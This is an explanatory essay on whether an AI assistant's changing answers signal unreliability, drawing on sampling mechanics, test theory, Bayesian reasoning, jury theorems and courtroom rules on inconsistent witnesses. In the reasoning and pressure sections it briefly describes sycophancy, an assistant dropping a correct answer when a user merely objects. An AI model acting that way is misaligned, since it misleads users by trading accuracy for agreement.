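# Does an AI assistant's inconsistency across turns show that it is unreliable?

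## What counts as inconsistency, and why an assistant's answers vary

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that uses a large language model to reply to written messages. It may give different answers when a user asks the same question twice. Suppose a user asks what year the Brooklyn Bridge opened, and the assistant answers 1883. A few minutes later, in the same conversation, the user asks when the public could first cross the bridge, and the assistant answers 1884. The user says this doesn't sound right, and the assistant apologises and says that the bridge opened in 1883.

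The correct year is 1883, so the assistant was right in two of its three answers, including the last. But the user may not know that, and over three turns (a turn is one message and its reply) has seen the date change twice, the second time after a mild objection. The user would naturally doubt the date now, and perhaps also whatever else the assistant said that afternoon. Whether either doubt is reasonable depends partly on what made the answer change.

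### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the procedure with small numbers. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

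pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it increases. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

In their example, a customer-support assistant has four possible next moves, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table below shows the probability of each move at three temperatures. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the chance that two independent runs pick different moves.

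| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

The model and the request are the same in both runs. Once one token differs, later tokens tend to differ too, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one.

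Sampling changes some answers more often than others. If a model puts 99 percent of its probability on 1883, about one in a hundred fresh conversations will produce a different date. If it splits 60 to 40 between 1883 and 1884, two fresh conversations will disagree 48 percent of the time. This is the main reason to think that a changed answer might be evidence of error, since the model's probability may be split between conflicting answers. Answers can also vary for harmless reasons, for example because there are two equally good ways to phrase the same fact.

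Besides the latest question, the "text so far" can include the operating company's instructions, the earlier conversation (including the assistant's own replies), and any documents or search results that the system has fetched. When the user in the example objected, the model's input contained both dates and the objection, so its third answer was based on a different input from its first, even though the subject had not changed. Hydari and Iqbal also list causes outside the model, such as a web page changing between two searches or the provider updating the model.

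### Why answers differ even at temperature zero

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one. Software that offers a "temperature zero" setting normally skips the random draw and picks that token, a method called greedy decoding. Even then, the same input often produces different outputs, though in theory it should produce the same one every time.

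The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and staff at the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the resulting variation mostly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. Usually the effect is too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can reverse their ranking, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*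 (2026) also explains.

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that keep the order of addition fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test on a workload that normally took 26.

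The evidence suggests that, at temperature zero, an assistant's answer changes much less often than its text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave 256 school mathematics problems to a smaller Qwen model, then swapped one low-level software component for another that does the same calculation differently. The text changed on 55 percent of the problems, compared with fewer than 1 percent across repeated runs without the swap. With the swap, the share of correct answers went from 90.2 to 92.6 percent, which Verma does not treat as a real difference in quality. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured correctness directly and found that repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in whether the answer was right in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, depending on the model and question set.

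Outside developers mostly cannot choose temperature zero for the newest assistants. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave the setting out. Developers cannot switch off reasoning in either Claude model, though the model determines when and how much to reason. To find out how much such an assistant's answers vary, someone has to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers.

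### Repeat, reword, challenge

There are three common ways of doing that. One is repeating the question, which means asking it again in the same words in a fresh conversation. The input is then the same, so any change comes from sampling, the server, or outside material such as search results.

Faghih and colleagues distinguish a question from its wordings. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are two wordings of one question. A model receives them as different inputs, and the procedure described above doesn't guarantee that it will assign the same probabilities after each. A test of wording alone puts each wording in its own conversation. The Brooklyn Bridge user asked both times in the same conversation, so the model's first answer was part of the input to its second.

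A user challenges an answer by disputing it in the same conversation. "Are you sure?" contains no information about bridges, while "My guidebook says 1884" contains a little evidence that the assistant should take into account. If the assistant changes its answer after a challenge, it may be responding to the objection itself or to the evidence offered with it, or it may have drawn a second time from the same uncertain probabilities.

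### Real and apparent contradictions

Strictly speaking, a contradiction is a pair of answers that cannot both be true, such as the two dates for the opening of the Brooklyn Bridge. No sensible reading of the second question makes 1884 correct. Workmen crossed the bridge before the public did, but counting their crossings would make the date earlier.

Many changed answers don't count as inconsistency. Sometimes the question has changed without the user noticing. An assistant may answer "When did they build the Brooklyn Bridge?" with the dates of construction, which began more than a decade before the opening. If it gives a different answer to "When did it open?", it has made no mistake. Researchers also have to guard against changing the question by accident. Faghih and colleagues used language models to generate rewordings and other models to check that the meaning had stayed the same. Human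 annotators then examined 1,072 pairs and agreed with the automatic check on 97 to 98 percent of them, which is a good rate but still leaves a few disagreements in every hundred pairs.

New information can also make a different answer correct. If the user adds, "I mean the next bridge up the river," the assistant should change its answer from 1883 to 1909, the year the Manhattan Bridge opened. An assistant that repeated 1883 to stay consistent would be giving the wrong answer.

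Many apparent inconsistencies are only differences in level of detail. The two birthplaces in the Feynman experiment are both true because Queens is part of New York City, but a program that compares the texts letter by letter would count them as different. "The early 1880s" and "24 May 1883" are also compatible. Some questions have no single correct answer. If an assistant recommends walking across the bridge at sunrise on Monday and at dusk on Tuesday, its suggestion has changed, but the user can't judge its grasp of facts from that change.

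### Being right and being consistent

"Reliable" has two meanings. In everyday speech, a reliable source is one that tends to be right, and the word has that meaning here unless test theory is mentioned. Test theory is the branch of statistics behind examinations and psychological questionnaires, and in it reliability means consistency. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines the reliability of test scores as how consistent they are across occasions, editions of the test, or raters. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) similarly describes it as consistency over replications of a measurement. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly reliable in test theory's sense, even though its readings are wrong. Similarly, a model can make a stable error, which is a wrong answer that it gives every time.

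Test theory has names for two of the three tests. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between results when the same people take the same test twice. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between two versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applies both to language models, with the repeated prompt corresponding to the first and the reworded prompt to the second. The challenge has no counterpart in either, because neither usually involves disputing the test-taker's answers.

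The terms borrowed from test theory usually describe total scores, so they need some care when applied to single answers. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly on Monday and 80 on Tuesday, its totals would match even if it got a different 80 right each day. A user who asks when a bridge was built cares about that one answer.

Calibration is another property, the match between an assistant's confidence and how often it is right. About 70 percent of the answers it marks as 70 percent certain should be correct. An assistant that says 1883 in one conversation and 1884 in another, each time adding that it is only half sure, has contradicted itself but may still be well calibrated. Honesty is a separate property that concerns whether speakers say what they believe is true, and it is harder to apply to a model than to a person. A human witness who changes a date may be lying or may have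 misremembered. A model can change a date with no intent to mislead, because its answers are sampled at random and the two dates had similar probabilities.

### The argument from inconsistency

Someone who comes away from the Brooklyn Bridge exchange trusting the assistant less is probably reasoning along these lines:

1. A reliable source gives the same answer to the same question.
2. This assistant gave different answers to the same question.
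3. So it is less likely to be right on that question.
4. So its other answers deserve less trust too.

The first premise seems obviously true because it draws on two meanings of "reliable", consistent and right. If the word means consistent, the premise is true by definition but has no bearing on whether the source's answers are true. If it means right, the premise always holds only for a source that is always right, and only on questions with one correct answer. A source that is right nine times in ten may well contradict itself occasionally. The second premise is a factual claim about the exchange, and it is false whenever the contradiction is only apparent.

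Logic alone gives a little of the conclusion about the date. When two answers truly contradict each other, at least one is wrong. To go further, and say that an answer is more doubtful because the assistant has wavered on it, one needs to know whether models waver more on questions they get wrong than on questions they get right. (The ratio between those two rates, the likelihood ratio, fixes how far belief should move.)

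A common measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score can be self-agreement, the share of a model's separately drawn answers to a question that match its most common answer. For example, a researcher might ask a model five questions ten times each and keep the most common answer to each. Three of these answers are correct, with self-agreement of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two are wrong, with 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher score in all but one (0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the researcher adds a sixth question and the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, that answer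 scores higher than all three correct ones, and the AUROC falls to 5/9, or about 0.56. One stable error in a small sample can therefore make self-agreement look nearly useless. A high AUROC also does not show that the scores are calibrated, because it depends only on their order and would be the same if every score were halved.

The final step goes from trust in one answer to trust in the assistant as a source. It matters more than the earlier steps because a user can look up one date but not everything the assistant has said. It also depends most on why the answer changed. If the model's probabilities were closely split on one date, the weakness may be limited to that date and a few similar facts. If the assistant changed its answer because it tends to agree with users whatever the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy, the same weakness could affect its answer to any question on which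 a user pushes back.

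## How much a changed answer should shift belief

When a user sees an assistant change an answer, two rates determine how far the user's trust should fall: how often reliable sources change their answers, and how often unreliable ones do. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these rates with what the user believed beforehand. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of 80 percent becomes 4 to 1:

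odds of "reliable" after the change = odds before × P(change | reliable) / P(change | unreliable)

P(change | reliable) is the probability of a change if the source is reliable, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. If unreliable sources change their answers five times as often as reliable ones, a change divides the odds that the source is reliable by five. If both kinds change equally often, the odds stay the same, even if the change looked strange. The same rule works for a single answer, with "right" and "wrong" in place of "reliable" and "unreliable".

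### A yes-or-no example

Suppose a source that answers yes-or-no questions is either firm, meaning it is right 95 percent of the time, or shaky, meaning it is right 50 percent of the time. A user who thinks a source is 80 percent likely to be firm asks it the same question twice. Assume for now that the two answers are independent for each kind of source, so whether one is right doesn't change the chance that the other is.

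Two answers to a yes-or-no question disagree when exactly one of them is right. If a source is right with probability p, its two answers therefore disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.095 for the firm source and 0.5 for the shaky one. Disagreement multiplies the user's odds that the source is firm by 0.095/0.5, or 0.19. This lowers the odds from 4:1 to 0.76:1, and the probability from 80 percent to about 43 percent. Agreement has probability 0.905 for the firm source and 0.5 for the shaky one, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.81 and raises the probability from 80 percent to about 88 percent.

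A changed answer should shift belief much more than a repeated one, because firm sources rarely change their answers. Both firm sources and those that guess often repeat an answer, since even two tosses of a coin match half the time.

The user may care more about a source's answers than about what kind of source it is. The table assumes the user starts with no opinion on whether the right answer is yes or no.

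| | Source is firm | First answer is right | Answer to some other question is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repeat | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| After disagreement | 43% | 50% | 69% |
| After agreement | 88% | 94% | 90% |

The middle column shows answer-level trust, which is trust in one particular answer, and the last column shows source-level trust, which is trust in everything the source says. When the two answers disagree, the first has an even chance of being right whichever kind of source gave it, because "right then wrong" and "wrong then right" are equally probable. Trust on other questions falls from 86 to 69 percent because the user believes that a source is either firm on everything or shaky on everything. A user who thought the assistant might be shaky only on the dates of bridges would apply the lower figure only to those dates.

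A contrary source, which is right only 5 percent of the time, disagrees with itself with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, the same as a firm source. If the user starts out thinking a firm source is 15 times as likely as a contrary one, that ratio stays the same after any number of repeats, whatever the mix of yes and no. Asking a question whose answer the user already knows would help far more, since a firm source is 19 times as likely as a contrary one to get it right.

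Few sources are mostly wrong on every subject, but a source can easily be mostly wrong on some questions, such as those with a popular wrong answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that most of the errors two language models made on four sets of finance questions were ones they made consistently.

### An upper limit on accuracy

The same asymmetry appears when a question has many possible answers. Let m be the long-run share of fresh conversations in which a model gives its most common answer. The correct answer's share can't be larger than m, so the model is right at most m of the time. For example, if a model is asked when a bridge opened and answers 1883 in 60 percent of fresh conversations, it is right at most 60 percent of the time, and a user can work this out without knowing the correct year. But m sets no lower limit on accuracy, because a model that always gives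 the same wrong answer has m = 1.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) relates m, the share of the most common answer, to A, the chance that two independent draws match. A is the sum of the squares of all the shares. It is at most m, because no share exceeds m and the shares add up to one. It is also at least m², because m² is one of the squares, so m is at most √A. Accuracy is at most m, because the correct answer's share can't exceed the largest share, so accuracy is also at most √A. If two draws match half the time, a single draw can be right at most 71 percent of the time.

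A researcher who estimates m from a few draws will tend to overestimate it. For example, a model split evenly between two answers has m = 0.5, but in a sample of two draws the most common answer has a share of either 0.5 or 1, and the average is 0.75. The rate of matching pairs is an unbiased estimate of A.

A wrong answer can be very common only if the model's errors concentrate on it. If no wrong answer to any question ever made up more than half of the wrong draws, none could make up more than half of all draws, so any answer with a share above 50 percent would be correct. This guarantee can't hold for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer.

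Khanbayov and Kurban tested how concentrated errors are by having three image-reading models answer questions about charts, each drawn in eight styles that didn't change the correct answer. When a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up a median of between two thirds and three quarters of its wrong answers, depending on the model. The share was higher in about half the cases, so even a 75 percent share didn't guarantee that the answer was right. Measuring this also requires an answer key, which a user asking a real question doesn't have.

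A related limit applies to averages over many questions, whether the answers come from repeated draws or from different people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that the average accuracy of a group of annotators is at most the square root of their average rate of agreement. Take two equally accurate annotators who give the same label to 64 percent of items. They match whenever both are right, so both are right on at most 64 percent. If one annotator's being right never makes the other less likely to be right, the chance that both are right is at least their accuracy squared. Their accuracy is therefore at most 80 percent. Without that condition the bound can fail, because two annotators who were each right on exactly the items the other got wrong could each be right half the time and never match.

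Test theory similarly limits a test's validity to the square root of its reliability. Reliability here means consistency, and validity means the correlation between a test's scores and whatever the examiner wants to measure or predict. In *Measurement*, Lane gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.81, whose scores could correlate with another measure at up to 0.90, though Lane thinks a correlation that high is very unlikely in practice.

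The derivation in the Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* begins by splitting each score into a true score and an error:

1. The errors average zero and have no correlation with the true scores, so the variance of the scores is the variance of the true scores plus that of the errors.
2. A second, parallel test has the same true scores and equally large errors, and its errors have no correlation with those of the first. The correlation between the two tests is then the fraction of the variance that comes from true scores.
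3. That fraction is also the square of the correlation between a test's scores and the true scores. So scores correlate with true scores at the square root of the reliability, and with anything else that is unrelated to the errors at no more than that.

The "true score" here is the average someone would get over endless repetitions, and it may be wrong. The Personality Project describes how the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose observations did not match his own. Later researchers found that observers differ from one another by consistent amounts. Repetition cannot reveal such an error, because the observer makes it every time. Correlation can't reveal it either, because a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still correlates perfectly with true weight. In this respect, the limit on m is more useful to an AI assistant's user, since it concerns how often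 an answer is right.

### Witnesses who agree

These limits cap accuracy. When agreement should raise confidence is a separate question, which philosophers have worked out in most detail for human witnesses. In 1946 C. I. Lewis imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". He argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable even if each report alone is weak evidence, because there are so many possible false stories that false witnesses would rarely tell the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the debate that followed.

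Agreement between two independent witnesses can be strong evidence even when each is usually wrong. Suppose a crime has 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 30 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 1 to 30 percent. If the second independently names Smith too, it rises to about 95 percent. With only two equally likely suspects, and witnesses who are right 60 percent of the time, their agreement raises the probability of guilt only to 69 percent, because two mistaken witnesses are bound to name the same person.

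Lewis held that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. In 1985 Laurence BonJour, then a leading defender of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, argued instead that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish their truthfulness by itself. Lewis is right if "independent" means that, once we fix whether the story is true, one witness's report has no effect on the probability of the other's. The likelihood ratios of the two reports then multiply. If each report alone leaves the probability of the story unchanged, each ratio is one, and so is their product. In the example, witnesses who named suspects at random would leave the probability for Smith at 1 percent even when they agreed.

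Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson published proofs of this result, but the debate has continued. Huemer later rejected the definition of independence behind it. William Roche argued that BonJour needed only witnesses whose individual reports leave the story at 50 percent. That is a different condition, because a report that put Smith at 50 percent would be strong evidence in a case with 100 suspects. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche also argues that coherentists can accept individual credibility, because they deny only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. These replies may well rescue coherentism as a theory of justification, but they don't give a user any reason to gain confidence from agreement among answers that are individually worthless.

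Suppose the witnesses are independent and partly credible. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann describe coherence as a property that raises confidence in what such sources report, other things being equal. But Olsson proved that no informative measure of coherence guarantees that more coherence means a higher probability of truth. Bovens and Hartmann reached a similar conclusion by a different route, both in that book and in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*.

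This is because the ranking can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. Suppose two witnesses name the same suspect, and each has some chance of knowing the culprit and otherwise picks at random from the full list of suspects. The table gives the probability that they are right.

| Chance that each witness knows | 2 suspects | 10 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 93% |

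Agreement on one of ten names is more striking than agreement on one of two, and some measures count it as more coherent. But when the witnesses are poor, it is less likely to be true. A measure that ranked agreement on one of two names as more coherent would fail for the better witnesses, whose agreement on one of ten is more likely to be true. Olsson's proof lets the story's initial probability differ between cases, as it does here, while holding the witnesses' reliability fixed. Bovens and Hartmann hold both fixed and compare sets of three different statements, and which set is more likely to be true also reverses as reliability changes. Critics dispute what a fair comparison should hold fixed, and whether coherence should depend only on the content of the reports.

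For repeated answers, the practical consequence is limited, because agreement raises the probability above its starting point of 50 or 10 percent in all four cells of the table. But the amount of agreement alone does not determine how much confidence it deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that incoherence can still be a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

### Juries and shared errors

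The best-known argument for trusting agreement among many sources is the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns a group that votes between two options, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. For example, three voters who are each right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority 78 percent of the time.

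The size of the margin matters too. If each voter is right with probability p, and the majority wins by d votes, the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), assuming neither option was more likely at the start. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of a panel of 14 advisers with p = 0.7. Before anyone votes, the panel's decision has a 94 percent chance of being right, but after an 8–6 split that falls to 84.5 percent. The formula depends only on the margin, so an 8–6 majority is as likely to be right as a 2–0 majority.

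That holds only if p is known in advance. If an unidentified source from the earlier example gave 14 independent answers to one question, an 8–6 split would be overwhelming evidence that it was shaky. A firm source would split that way about three times in 100,000, and a shaky one about 37 percent of the time.

Condorcet's premise of independence is hard to satisfy, because voters who never speak to each other may still have seen the same misleading evidence and will then tend to be wrong together. We can remove this dependence by looking only at cases with the same evidence, but in some of those cases most voters will be wrong, and adding more voters then makes a wrong majority more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's premises of independence and competence, because if we describe the circumstances in enough detail to make the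 votes independent, we will usually include some in which the voters are not competent.

Answers drawn from one model in separate conversations can be independent once the question is fixed, but they all come from the same probabilities. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time on four fifths of a set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 percent of the time on the rest because of a common misconception. Its single answers are right 80 percent of the time overall. The majority of many draws would also be right about 80 percent of the time, because it would be right on nearly all of the easy questions and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones. Someone who put 80 percent into Condorcet's theorem would wrongly expect the majority to be right almost always. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that with an unlimited number of voters, the majority's error rate equals the probability of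 a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated". They show that larger groups still do better under weaker conditions, though they remain fallible. One condition is that favourable circumstances are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. The model in the example doesn't meet this condition, because it is right 20 percent of the time on some questions but doesn't have any on which it is right 80 percent of the time.

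Answers can also depend on each other more directly, as they do within one conversation. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines a similar problem within a single chain of reasoning, where developers may stop a model early once its provisional answer has stayed the same for several checks. Each check shares most of its reasoning with the one before, so an early mistake affects them all. When chains are sampled separately, other lines of reasoning can outvote a mistake.

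Using several different models reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority label from 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

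effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation. Nine models with r = 0.391 count as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the limit would be ten.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs. Kohli calculates that these unanimous labels would have been right 99.99 percent of the time if the models' errors had been independent. They were right 90.9 percent of the time, so the odds that a unanimous label was right were about 10 to 1 instead of about 10,000 to 1. People often disagree about the sentence pairs used, and some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose.

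That explanation is less plausible for legal questions with a fixed answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

### When pressure causes the change

If a user challenges the first answer, the second is partly a response to the objection, which makes the two answers dependent in another way. The likelihood-ratio rule still applies, but the ratio is now between how often the assistant changes a wrong first answer when challenged and how often it changes a right one.

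Suppose an assistant is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, and a user asks "Are you sure?" after each answer. If the assistant then changes 75 percent of its wrong answers but only 10 percent of its right ones, a change lowers the probability that its first answer was right from 80 to 35 percent. The user should then prefer the new answer.

Suppose instead that the assistant gives way 75 percent of the time when wrong and 70 percent of the time when right. The change multiplies the odds on the first answer by 0.70/0.75, or 0.93, which lowers the probability that it is right from 80 to 79 percent. If the assistant had stood by its answer, the probability would have risen only to 83 percent. The user has good evidence that this assistant gives way easily, but almost none about which answer is correct. Since there are only two possible answers, the new one has a 21 percent chance of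 being right, so a user who accepts it will usually be replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

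## Inconsistent statements in court, as signs of error and of lying

Courts often deal with people who change their answers, and they have formal rules for it. If a witness to a robbery tells police that the getaway car was blue, then testifies a year later that it was green, the defence lawyer can confront the witness with the earlier statement. American lawyers call this impeachment by prior inconsistent statement, where impeachment means any attack on a witness's credibility.

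### What jurors may do with an earlier statement

Rule 613 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs how lawyers in US federal courts use a witness's earlier statements. Under the current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a lawyer ordinarily can't bring in outside proof of an earlier inconsistent statement, such as testimony from the officer who recorded it, until the witness has had a chance to explain or deny it. Sometimes the explanation removes the inconsistency, for example if the officer wrote down the wrong colour or had asked about a different car.

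If the inconsistency remains, jurors could take the earlier statement as a reason to doubt the witness or as evidence that the car was blue. The second use conflicts with the hearsay rule, which generally stops lawyers from proving a fact with something a person said outside the trial. Rule 801(d)(1)(A) long made an exception only for earlier statements under oath at a formal proceeding. If the witness had said "blue" in an ordinary police interview, a judge would, on request, tell jurors that they could use the statement as a reason to doubt the witness but not as proof of the car's colour.

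The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules, considered that instruction confusing and voted 8–1 for an amendment that would make it unnecessary. It argued that hearsay is much less dangerous when the person who made the statement is in court and lawyers can ask about both versions. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted the amendment in April, effective 1 December 2026. From then, jurors may treat any inconsistent earlier statement by a witness as evidence that what it says is true, if the witness testifies and can be cross-examined about it. Judges can still exclude a statement that is likely to mislead or prejudice the jury.

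The old rule let jurors trust the witness less but mostly kept them from considering which of the two statements was right, which the new rule allows. Colin Miller, a law professor, objected that a jury could now convict someone solely on a statement the witness no longer stands by. The committee responds in its note that the rule governs only what jurors may hear, not how much evidence a conviction needs.

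Miller's worry has some basis, because the earlier version is sometimes the false one. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, describe two Michigan teenagers who confessed to a murder in 2000 and then withdrew their confessions, saying that the police had coerced them. Other people placed them at a party miles from the crime, but the confessions outweighed the alibi. The two spent more than six months in prison before the real killer confessed. (Courts admit defendants' own statements under a separate rule, but the problem of choosing between versions is the same.)

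A statement can also be inconsistent because of what it leaves out. Lawyers may impeach a witness by omission if the earlier statement lacks a fact that the witness would naturally have mentioned. In *Jenkins v. Anderson* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use this argument against a man who claimed self-defence at his murder trial but had not reported the stabbing for about two weeks. The word "naturally" matters because a witness who told the officer about the car but not the driver's watch may have had no reason to think of the watch.

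Courts are more cautious about consistency as a sign of truth. Rule 801(d)(1)(B) admits earlier statements that match the testimony, but only in reply to an attack on the witness. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that if the witness is accused of having a motive to invent the story, the matching statement must predate that motive. Someone with a reason to lie can tell the same lie many times, so later repetitions don't rebut the accusation.

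### Mistaken or lying

A witness who describes the same car first as blue and then as green may be mistaken or may be lying, and which it is affects how much of the witness's other testimony to doubt. Misremembering the colour of a car seen at night is only a weak reason to doubt the witness's account of a conversation the next morning. A lie about the colour is a stronger reason, because the witness may have the same motive to lie about anything else that could affect the verdict.

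California's criminal jury instructions tell jurors not to reject testimony automatically because of inconsistencies, but to consider whether the differences are important and remember that people honestly forget things. If jurors decide that a witness deliberately lied about something significant, they should consider believing nothing the witness says, or they may accept the parts they think are true and ignore the rest.

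That advice is a mild form of an old legal maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". Even judges who took the maxim seriously tied it to dishonesty. In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), Justice Joseph Story wrote that courts were bound to apply it when witnesses spoke falsely about facts they could hardly be mistaken about, such as the country of their birth. Modern courts mostly let jurors choose whether to apply it, and limit it to deliberate falsehoods on material points (those that could affect the outcome). John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, thought the maxim worthless even in this form, because jurors can disbelieve a witness anyway.

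Taken literally, the maxim assumes, like the earlier example of firm and shaky sources, that a source is either firm on every subject or shaky on every subject. It also assumes that shaky sources are wrong about everything, but ordinary liars say some things that are true.

Psychologists have studied how jurors respond to inconsistencies by showing volunteers staged trials. In an experiment published in 1996, Garrett Berman and Brian Cutler showed mock jurors one of four versions of a videotaped trial that relied mainly on an eyewitness's testimony. In one version the eyewitness was consistent. In the others, the eyewitness added information missing from the pretrial statements, contradicted those statements, or gave contradictory testimony on the stand. Mock jurors were less likely to convict after any of the three inconsistent versions, and contradictions had a larger effect than additions.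 In 1995, Berman, Douglas Narby and Cutler had found that inconsistency about central details made mock jurors less likely to convict.

These experiments show how jurors react, but they can't show whether the reaction is correct, because the eyewitness was following a script. Brewer and Burke found in 2002 that an eyewitness's confidence influenced mock jurors more than consistency did. A juror can reasonably acquit because of a contradiction without knowing whether the eyewitness lied or misremembered, since either explanation may leave a reasonable doubt when the case depends on one person's account.

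### Why a liar may be the consistent one

Many people go further and take inconsistency as a sign of lying. Hudson, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *The devil is in the detail*, cite a survey in which 82 percent of police officers thought truthful people's successive statements were more consistent than liars'. Members of the public also look for inconsistency. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, 95 percent of non-autistic participants' explanations of how they judged a speaker mentioned verbal inconsistency. One participant was suspicious of a second account partly because it had extra details.

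In 1999 the Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed that liars might be more consistent than truthful people, an idea known as "repeat versus reconstruct". Liars want to seem consistent, so in a second interview they try to repeat what they said in the first. Truthful people worry less about this and think back to the event itself. Memory doesn't replay an event the same way each time, so they leave out some things they mentioned before and remember others for the first time.

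To test the idea, researchers compare two accounts detail by detail. The accounts may agree on a detail or contradict each other about it. A detail may also appear only in the first account (an omitted detail, which psychologists call "forgotten") or only in the second (an added detail, which they call "reminiscent").

Hudson and colleagues tried this with 160 people, most of them students. The 87 truth tellers watched a nature documentary for six and a half minutes. The 73 liars stole a USB stick and got a one-page summary of the documentary to use as an alibi. Everyone then had to convince an interviewer that they had been watching the documentary. Three minutes after the first interview, they heard that there had been a problem with their statement and they would have to give it again. The table shows the average number of details per person.

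| | Truth tellers | Liars |
|---|---|---|
| In both accounts | 54.9 | 50.1 |
| Omitted from the second | 84.6 | 76.7 |
| Added in the second | 46.0 | 30.1 |

The hypothesis was half right. Truth tellers added significantly more details, but liars did not repeat significantly more or omit significantly less. Liars were slightly more consistent only if added details count as inconsistency, and even then the two groups overlapped a good deal. A rough calculation from the averages and the spread around them gives the number of added details an AUROC of about 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing.

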